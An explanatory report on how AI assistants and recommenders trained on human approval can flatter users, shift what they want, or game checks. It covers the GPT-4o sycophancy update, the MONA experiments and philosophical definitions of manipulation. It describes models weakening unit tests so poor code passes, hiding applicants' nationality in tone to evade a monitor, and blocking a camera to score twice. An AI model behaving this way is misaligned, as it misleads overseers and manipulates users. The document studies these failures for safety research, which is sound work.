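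The predictor was accurate at first. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained two versions with different weights on the predicted hearts and randomly assigned each user to one of these or to a version trained without hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in real hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
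|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users did give more hearts, so much of what the chatbot learned pleased people. Its tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert raters' preferences, fell as the weight on hearts rose. The predictor also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

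The farewells show how simulator exploitation and real approval can occur together. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, probably because people often say goodbye after a pleasant conversation. The version that weighted hearts most heavily learned to reproduce this sign of satisfaction even when the user wasn't satisfied, and it said goodbye again and again to a user who was typing gibberish.

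Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so Han and colleagues oversampled these messages to make up 100,000 of the million training examples. If 2% of those hearts came from users who were vulnerable in the way Williams and colleagues imagined, the predictor would be trained on about 2,000 examples of messages that pleased them. That might be enough for it to learn to treat these users differently, if what they wrote showed that they were vulnerable.

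### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that the company released to the public on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

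OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company has published no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, and it says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have contributed in some cases. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

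Before the release, the automatic tests looked good, and a small number of real users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the new version because the trial users approved of it, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of wider use, including feedback from users, the company concluded that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday and began restoring the old version on the Monday.

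A test on real people can detect simulator exploitation, but it could not detect this failure because the users' approval was real. The trial also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of response used to train the update, so a good result mainly showed that the training had worked. The testers' unease was more informative because it came from a different source.

### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

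Evidence from another company's assistant suggests that this preference is not limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or script every message to a romantic partner. Even the most common kind of severe case, the distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

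In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. But the conversations were not randomly assigned, and only some users leave ratings. Those with potential for harm were also more common in personal matters such as relationships, where people may be readier to click thumbs-up anyway. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm, so training on its scores would not reliably discourage such replies.

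Waiting before asking for a rating might help in some of these cases. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted, regretted it immediately, and said the words were not their own. But most users who acted on a false belief the assistant had confirmed kept believing it and would presumably still have rated the conversation highly.

### Human judgement as an independent check

When training on ratings goes wrong, people might still catch the mistakes by reviewing the system's work before using it. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that such a review is weaker evidence of the work's quality when the system contains a model of human judgement. They imagine a very capable AI system that designs the public transport network for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, where it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting figures and arguments.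 They must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

If the system knows about transport but little about people's judgement, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the system had no means of making a bad plan look convincing. If it has modelled what people approve of, the plan may merely suit the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The output of a system that models human judgement shares more information with the reviewers' verdict, so the verdict is a less independent check. They compare this to an exam, which mostly measures the ability to pass exams when a student has practised only on past papers instead of studying the subject.

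Suppose that 1% of all possible plans are good and look good to reviewers, 4% are bad but look good, and the remaining 95% are bad and look bad. A system that picks at random from the plans reviewers will like always passes review, but its plan is good only 20% of the time. Another system uses engineering knowledge to find a good plan half the time and otherwise produces a random bad one. Its plans pass about 52% of the time, and passing raises the probability that a plan is good from 50% to about 96%. For the first system, passing leaves the probability at 20%, because reviewers approve every plan it proposes.

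The first system seeks only approval, but a system with a model of human judgement need not be that bad. People also don't want to be fooled, and a system that had learned this preference and acted on it would avoid misleading plans. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that the review then depends on the system having learned that preference correctly, which is one of the things the review was supposed to check. They also admit that a system without any model of people would be hard to build and hard to use. Even a transport network is for people, so the task reveals something about them.

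### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, objected that a system cannot do work that satisfies people without knowing something about what they want. He agreed that the risk rises when reviews are less independent, but thought this mattered far less than finding a training method that gives the system the right aims.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) continues the argument in a conversation. The argument there depends on what overseers check. If they check only results, such as whether an equation has the right solution, their feedback may contain little information about people. If they also check how the system reasoned, they have to use human standards of good reasoning, because no one knows how to write down a standard that does not depend on people. The system then learns what its overseers find acceptable. A developer who wants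 to keep it ignorant of people would therefore have to give up overseeing its reasoning, and Shah thinks such oversight could make AI much safer.

Shah had not fully appreciated this drawback of oversight before the conversation, and he accepted that it strengthened Garrabrant's case somewhat. He still held that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. He roughly guessed that overseeing the reasoning of a physics system might multiply its information about people by ten, while overseeing a sales system would add perhaps 1%, because selling already requires so much information about people. He therefore favours using AI for physics and engineering ahead of sales and marketing, however developers train it.

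By then, Garrabrant's main reason had also changed. He expected overseers to find it fairly easy to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but very hard to tell honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder, but was more optimistic that oversight could detect the difference. He also doubted that keeping an extremely capable system ignorant of people would protect anyone, since a system with its own goals could learn about them when that became useful.

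A planner that searches over simulated human responses has to model people, because it uses the model to choose its plans. Its developers can still keep some human judgements out of its score. They might train on users' ratings but have experts review the results by other standards, or ask for a review from someone the plan has not affected. These judgements become less independent with repeated use. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that when reviewers reject a plan, the developers change the system and try again, and over many attempts this favours versions whose faults the reviewers miss. They expect this selection to be weaker than a direct search for approval, because it happens once per redesign, while the search applies to every plan.

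## The incentive to change what people want

People are easier to please when they want things that are easy to provide. The fitness coach benefited from this immediately when it talked its user out of running ten kilometres, because she rated the message afterwards. A planner that looks further ahead can also accept a poor response now in return for better ones later. Suppose a coach spends the first week wearing down her goals, which earns a 3, and then earns an 8 every week because she no longer expects much. After two weeks it has 11 points, while a coach that earns a 6 each week with honest advice has 12. After ten weeks it has 75 points and the honest coach has 60.

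A planner's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its score. Developers often lengthen the horizon to improve whole conversations. Naous and colleagues cite five projects from 2025 and 2026 that train assistants on multi-turn conversations with a simulated user.

The incentive matters only if people's wants can change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence from psychology and economics that they do. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate, so even asking people what they want can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Values are the most stable of these,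 so a planner that looks only a few messages ahead would probably gain more by trying to change wants and goals.

### Decision processes with changing preferences

Engineers usually describe planning over several steps as a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the world is in a state s_t and the system takes an action a_t. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R assigns each step a numerical reward, and the planner maximises the total reward. R stays the same throughout, so the model suits a board game better than a person whose tastes may change.

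Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow the reward function to change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible human states θ;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person;
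- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the value that a person in state θ would give to that step.

One action can therefore change both the world and the person, and the value of an event can depend on θ. R_θ also covers events that happen while the person is in some other state. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when he is drunk.

To add up a total, the planner needs to know which θ to use to score each step. If no single plan is best under every θ that the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. A developer who treats θ as part of the world's state and uses a single reward function is still choosing how to score each step. The most straightforward version uses the person's preferences at that step, which rewards a coach for wearing down someone's goals.

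### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. By his original preferences, a step without conspiracy theories is worth 10 and a step with them is worth −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values the theories at 100 and their absence at −100.

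Carroll and colleagues call the sum of R_θₜ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over all steps the real-time reward, because it evaluates each step using Bob's current state θ_t. The original Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100, and the new Bob gives each later one 100. Over H steps, showing Bob a conspiracy theory every time earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H. The alternative is the initial reward, which evaluates every step using Bob's starting state θ₀.

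| Steps | Do nothing, by current preferences | Always show theories, by current preferences | Do nothing, by initial preferences | Always show theories, by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

A planner that uses current preferences leaves Bob alone when its horizon is two steps, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist when its horizon is three or more. Compared with doing nothing, the first step loses 110 points and each later one gains 90, so two later steps are enough for a net gain. The simulator predicts Bob's response correctly, since he does come to like the theories.

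Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for problems without chance, in which the person has two possible states and can't return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without the change, then changing the person yields more total real-time reward over any sufficiently long horizon. The person's objection to being changed counts only while they still hold it, so the reward that comes later eventually outweighs it. Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period use roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

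Someone could defend the plan by saying that, if the numbers are right, Bob ends up much better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that the total treats the ratings of two different Bobs as amounts on a common scale, and philosophers dispute whether they are. The original Bob could also protest that his −100 should grow with the horizon, so that no number of later steps could outweigh it. The new Bob could raise his own numbers in reply, and so on without end. Nobody can settle whether the plan wrongs Bob just by adding up the ratings, though these objections don't prove that it does.

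### Scoring by what the person wanted at the start

When every step is judged by Bob's initial preferences, doing nothing wins at every horizon, as the last two columns of the table show. But the planner can still have an incentive to change Bob if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system. His initial preferences then give every conspiracy theory 100 points, so the planner keeps showing them. If he later loses interest on his own, the best plan under the initial reward is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

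A developer can end up with this objective by learning a user's preferences once and then training an assistant to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. If a therapy chatbot's user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him in a state where he asks for more of the same.

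Scoring plans by a person's initial preferences does not always stop a planner from changing those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him dislike being one. A planner that scores by his first ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10. Changing his preferences is not a means to a higher score, so the planner has no "control incentive" over them. They change anyway, as a side effect of the plan. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best plan makes preferences develop differently than they would if the planner did nothing.

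### A recommender that moved its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommender systems that could act on this incentive. These systems choose the posts, videos or products a person sees. Developers traditionally designed them to serve the user's immediate interests, but increasingly train them by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement.

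The study simulated all its users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. A user's preferences at step *t* are a vector u_t, which in the simulation amounts to an angle, and an item *x* is worth u_t · x to that user. At each step the recommender shows a list of items. The user picks one with a probability proportional to the item's share of the list multiplied by exp(β · u_t · x), so a user with a high β nearly always picks a close match. Users then drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. All users' preferences started near 130°. Carroll and colleagues made choices less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users' preferences towards those angles.

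The method for estimating preferences uses only the lists and the choices, which a company could record. A neural network takes a user's history and produces a probability for each possible set of preferences at the next step. The choice formula turns these into predicted choices from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users picked. The training data were 7,500 histories of ten steps each. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program repeatedly takes a list from the recommender, samples a choice from the predicted probabilities and adds both to the history.

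Forecasting a preference shift does not show whether the shift is bad, so Carroll and colleagues wanted to compare it with a natural baseline, the preferences users would have developed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, they would establish this baseline by giving users access to all content and the ability to take it in. As a rough substitute, they simulated the same users with a recommender that picks items at random. They then trained a penalised recommender that scores each chosen item under the user's current preferences, original preferences and natural baseline, and adds the three scores with equal weight.

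The table gives average totals over ten steps for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The short-sighted ones maximise only the next step's score.

| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | By original preferences | By the natural baseline | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
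| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and into one small range. As a result, it got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, which shifted preferences in the same direction but less strongly. However, the items users now picked had no value to them by their original preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both their original preferences and the natural baseline. It also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it might matter more to a company that sells advertising.

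The researchers also trained recommenders against the learned network, as a real company would have to. The penalty again worked, and the true sum was 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. The network predicted 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the recommenders correctly but predicted about twice the true sum for the unpenalised one. A developer who relied on such a forecast would underestimate how far a manipulative recommender moves people.

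The study shows that a system can learn to shift users' preferences when doing so is rewarded, and the researchers designed their simulated users so that it would be. It does not show how often a recommender would have that opportunity with real users. The method also depends on the choice formula, because the network learns what people want only from what they pick. If real users often click whatever is at the top of a page, a formula that ignores this will lead the network to infer that they like those items. In one test, a somewhat inaccurate formula made the estimated preferences only slightly worse. It also predicted new choices less well, which would alert a developer to the problem. But a formula can predict choices perfectly and still be wrong about what people want.

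### The heroin model

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong devised a thought experiment in which this happens. It also tests a common proposal for removing the incentive, which is to treat a person's preferences as fixed facts that the AI has to discover. An AI that regards preferences as fixed would seem to have no reason to change them.

The AI in the model can force heroin on a person or leave them alone. A person who receives it will desperately seek more, while a person left alone will mildly avoid it. The AI considers five simple preferences, from strong liking to strong dislike, with strengths *k* of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Heroin is worth *k* to the person, and going without is worth −*k*. The AI also considers compound preferences, such as strongly liking heroin if someone has forced it on you and mildly disliking it if not, which brings the total to 25.

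At first the AI knows only that people tend to think heroin is bad, so it gives a probability of 45% to each of the two simple dislikes. The expected value of forcing heroin is then at most

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15,

and the expected value of leaving the person alone is at least 1.15. The AI leaves them alone.

Next, the AI learns exactly how people react in both cases. It assumes that people always act on their preferences, so the only one of the 25 possibilities that fits both reactions is the compound preference described above. Under that preference, heroin is worth 2 to someone who has received it, and going without is worth 1 to someone who has not. The AI now forces heroin on the person, although it still treats their preferences as fixed. Its actions cannot change which of the 25 possibilities is true, so a guarantee that the AI cannot influence the preferences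 it is learning about would hold here but would not protect anyone.

Most people would say instead that heroin overwrites what a person wants. On that assumption, craving after a forced dose is no evidence about the original preference, and the AI should judge by the people it leaves alone, who mildly avoid heroin. Forcing heroin then most likely scores −1, and not forcing it scores 1. Learning to predict people better made a previously harmless AI harmful, and it cannot tell from observation which assumption is right, because both predict the same behaviour.

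A developer can't simply forbid compound preferences, because some of these changes are innocent. A woman who avoids olives until a friend persuades her to try one, and then buys them every week, behaves much like the person in the model. Her friend probably helped her discover something she likes. To treat olives and heroin differently, an AI needs an assumption about which experiences reveal what a person wants and which change it.

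### Shortening the horizon

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues find that shortening a planner's horizon helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. It is an obvious remedy because, in the conspiracy example, a planner that looked only two steps ahead left Bob alone. It also requires no theory of what people really want.

If changing a person's mind takes five conversations, a system trained only on single conversations cannot discover the full plan during training. Other kinds of influence can happen sooner, but their gains take time to outweigh their losses, as with Bob. In both cases a shorter horizon removes the incentive. But some influence helps at first and does harm later, such as a misleading headline that gets a click but lowers the reader's trust in the site. Only a planner with a longer horizon would count the lost trust, and avoiding such clickbait was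 one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also give the system an incentive to build up a habit that keeps people on the site for hours.

A kind of influence can also be optimal at medium horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that, eventually falling below zero. Doing nothing is best for horizons of up to 5 steps, influence is best from 6 to 15, and doing nothing is best again from 16. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either and could wrongly conclude that 10 was safe.

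For the systems in this report, the more important limit of a short horizon is that a message can change a person before they respond to it. The fitness coach's false reassurance earned its 8 immediately, so a one-step horizon would not have prevented it. The short-horizon recommender in the 2022 study also shifted its users' preferences, and the penalty helped it less than it helped the long-horizon recommender, which could plan ahead to avoid the shift. A short horizon also rules out useful plans, such as asking a clarifying question before writing any code, as CollabLLM did.

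### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the useful plans by getting the foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA adjusts it only according to

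r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. An assistant can therefore learn to ask a question now for the sake of a better answer later, as long as the overseer can see why that would help.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state and the rewards for its current action. In the conspiracy example, the MONA agent would not count the 100 points that Bob would award at later steps. The original Bob would say no if asked whether the system should show him a conspiracy theory. But the agent still gains by making the overseer think well of its current action, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA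 cannot prevent flattery in a single reply. If the overseer is Bob after he has come to believe in the conspiracies, he will approve of being shown more.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings where an agent could cheat by using one step to prepare for another. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the task had two steps. The ordinary and MONA versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward affected the training of the first step.

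In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a piece of code and then the code itself. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the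 nationalities, the ordinary model's decisions became much worse, while the MONA version's didn't change. The monitor had little effect on either result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid it in the tone.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. In the project's published data, re-examined in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all, but it cheated again when the horizon was too long.

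These tasks show that an agent can learn to prepare a later reward through steps that look harmless, and that cutting the link between earlier and later rewards can prevent this. Slowly lowering a user's expectations over several conversations has the same structure, so the method may well help there, but none of the tasks tested this or any other way of changing what a person wants.

### What the approval may depend on

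The protection works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on real or simulated results. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by giving the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking whether its decision was correct. The agent again soon learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy responded to the hints.

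Farquhar and colleagues place approval based on simulated outcomes near the unsafe end of their range. This includes running a conversation forward with a user simulator and scoring the outcome to give the overseer foresight. If the simulator is perfect and the agent itself plays out the rest of the episode, the agent's incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator cannot reward the agent for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out, so a more accurate user simulator would restore more of the incentive to change people. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer instead predict how useful an action will be, which limits the agent to plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee.

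This limit is also the method's main drawback. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would rarely if ever find such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. They also advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, because MONA does not prevent harm within a single step.

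Good approval may also be hard to obtain. In the grid experiment, the overseer's estimates came from a calculation of the intended behaviour, and no one has such a calculation for a conversation. Heath replaced the calculated estimates with those of a simple model trained on examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that fails this often has few chances to cheat, so its not cheating is weak evidence that the method is safe with learned approval.

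Heath suggests testing the method on recommender systems, where the harm could come from many small shifts in what users want. A short horizon would remove the reward for causing those shifts, but someone would still have to build an approval signal that measures what users value instead of how long they stay.

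## What counts as an unmanipulated response

A developer could also try to change the score so that a planner gets no credit for manipulating people. In the formula U = W + M + X, the planner would maximise W and ignore M, the part that comes from misleading people or changing their standards. But good teachers change people's standards too, so someone has to decide which kinds of influence belong in M. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation by AI agents.

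### Four test cases

Any definition of manipulation should give sensible answers in these cases, or a good reason to think again about them:

1. The music teacher. A pupil likes only film music. His teacher has him listen to string quartets every week, and after a year he prefers them.
2. The default. A form registers people as organ donors unless they tick a box to opt out. Registrations rise sharply, mostly because few people make the effort to change a default.
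3. The plane crashes. A man who doesn't want his friend to fly tells her about several recent crashes. They all happened, but he leaves out how rare crashes are, and she stays at home.
4. The reassurance. The fitness coach's false reassurance leads its user to give up on the ten kilometres, and she feels content.

Most people would probably accept the first, object to the last two and disagree about the second.

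### Three accounts from philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, groups most definitions into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. The best-known version, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily notice. This fits misdirection but leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people usually notice. A version that covers all non-rational influence is too broad, because it would count graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Counting emotions as reasons would exempt the warnings but leave open the original question of which emotional appeals are manipulative.

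The second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gives someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he fills Othello with groundless suspicion. Emotional blackmail is a standard counterexample. Someone who threatens to end a friendship may mean it, so the friend who gives in may not have misjudged the situation.

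In the third family of accounts, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Iago is a counterexample, because he deceives Othello without making it unpleasant to refuse him. Most defenders of this view claim only that such pressure is enough for manipulation, and accept that there are other kinds of manipulation.

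Some philosophers combine the last two and define manipulation as trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both lead people into mistakes, because pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on features such as hidden methods, exploited weaknesses and unwanted effects.

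Many accounts also require the manipulator to have certain intentions, which is hard to apply to software that tries many versions of a page and keeps the one that sells most. Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them a reason to respond as the manipulator wishes. This fits a planner that maximises R(h), since a response earns the same score whether a good reason or a trick produced it. But the honest fitness plan also counts as manipulation under this definition if the planner chose it only for its predicted rating. Klenk's definition is therefore a criticism of how the planner chooses, and it cannot separate manipulated responses from unmanipulated ones.

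### Definitions written for AI systems

In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) defines manipulation by its result. An agent has a manipulation incentive if its best strategy influences what someone else does and leaves them worse off. If the influence leaves them better off, the agent has a cooperation incentive. In Ward's example, two people each have an AI system that learns from its owner which of two vaccines to make. One system gains by poisoning the other system's owner, who can then no longer say which vaccine they want.

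Ward's definition is precise, but it covers poisoning and armed robbery, which people don't usually call manipulation. It also leaves out manipulation that helps the person. If a teacher tricks a student into taking a course that opens up a career, the definition counts that as cooperation. Finally, it needs a fixed standard for "worse off", which is missing when the influence changes what the person wants.

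Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the concept into four criteria and find a problem with each:

- Incentive. Influencing people raises the system's reward in training. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by accident.
- Intent. The system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve its objective. One possible test is whether it adapts to keep its influence when people start to react differently. Researchers have not agreed on a measure, but a definition without intent would count accidents.
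- Covertness. The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is unclear whether they must be unaware of the system itself, its training or its way of choosing. Asking people whether a system influenced them may also prompt them to say yes.
- Harm. The person would have been better off if the system had not acted. Someone has to judge which changes are bad, and for political views that judgement will be controversial.

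A stricter approach would count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn more would then count as manipulative, even though its whole purpose is to change what students believe and students may have asked for it.

Covertness is close to the philosophers' hidden influence, and harm is close to Ward's definition, so five tests remain. The table applies them to the four cases. Its last row assumes that a planner chose the influence because it scored well.

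| Test for manipulation | Music teacher | Default | Plane crashes | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if the pupil knows the aim | Yes, for most people | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No, unless his marks depend on it | No | No | No |
| Person is worse off | Depends which taste counts | Depends what they wanted | Yes, if the trip was worth taking | Only by her original goals |
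| Incentive and intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trickery account matches common judgments most closely, but it fails if the last case is changed slightly. Suppose the coach truthfully tells the woman that many people are happy running five kilometres, and never mentions ten again. Her goal still fades, though she believes nothing false. To call her new contentment a faulty state of mind, someone would have to decide that running ten kilometres was worth wanting.

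People disagree about the default for a different reason. Defenders of such nudges argue that a form has to have some default, so choosing one on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded train, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't give a man going to a job interview the right to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

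Developers and lawmakers have had to choose a definition anyway. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the one used at Google DeepMind, under which a manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The paper separates the harm in this process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from the harm of a bad outcome. In experiments with 10,101 people, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it influenced them, so a definition based on techniques could rule out different messages from one based on results. The European Union's AI Act requires both a prohibited technique and a harmful result. It bans practices such as subliminal techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it would probably allow the fitness coach's reassurance.

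### Choosing an uninfluenced person

A planner that avoids manipulation needs to know how an uninfluenced person would have responded. The simplest baseline is the person as they are before the system acts. By that standard, the music teacher manipulates a pupil who starts out disliking quartets, and a news service manipulates someone by correcting their false belief. It is also hard to establish what a person wants now. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The order of the questions also matters, and hunger changes how people weigh risks. A perfect simulator would reproduce all these differences, so it would give several answers about what the person wants.

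A second choice is who the person would have become if the system had done nothing, which allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But "nothing" is ambiguous. For a recommender system, Carroll and colleagues ask whether it means random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's system or no platform at all. The organ-donor form has no neutral option, because an empty box has to be treated in some way. People also change for the worse on their own. The woman might have given up running by April without the coach, and its reassurance could then be defended as only hastening that change. This standard also gives teachers and therapists no credit for helping people change in ways they would not have managed alone, although people go to them for that help.

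The comparison could instead be with how people change under a typical teacher, coach or assistant. The music teacher passes, and the donor form passes if it does what most such forms do. The idea has some support in philosophy, since Cohen counts departures from what people would expect in a situation as one sign of manipulation. But this standard would allow any manipulation that is already common. If most fitness programs flatter their users into lowering their goals, a new program that does the same would pass. The standard would also loosen over time, because each manipulative system that became popular would make the next one look more normal.

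The most attractive candidate is the response a person would give after reflection. The philosopher Richard Brandt described an ideal judge as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The woman who stayed at home would probably fly after calmly studying the accident rates, and the pupil would probably be glad of his lessons. However, nobody has ever been in this ideal state. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues argue that a developer cannot work out indirectly what people would want in it either, because that would take an accurate model of every way people's choices depart from what they really want. A developer could tell a language model to play the woman after perfect reflection, but would have no real responses to check its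 answer against. Someone would also have to decide what she reads while reflecting and in what order, and those decisions could change her conclusion.

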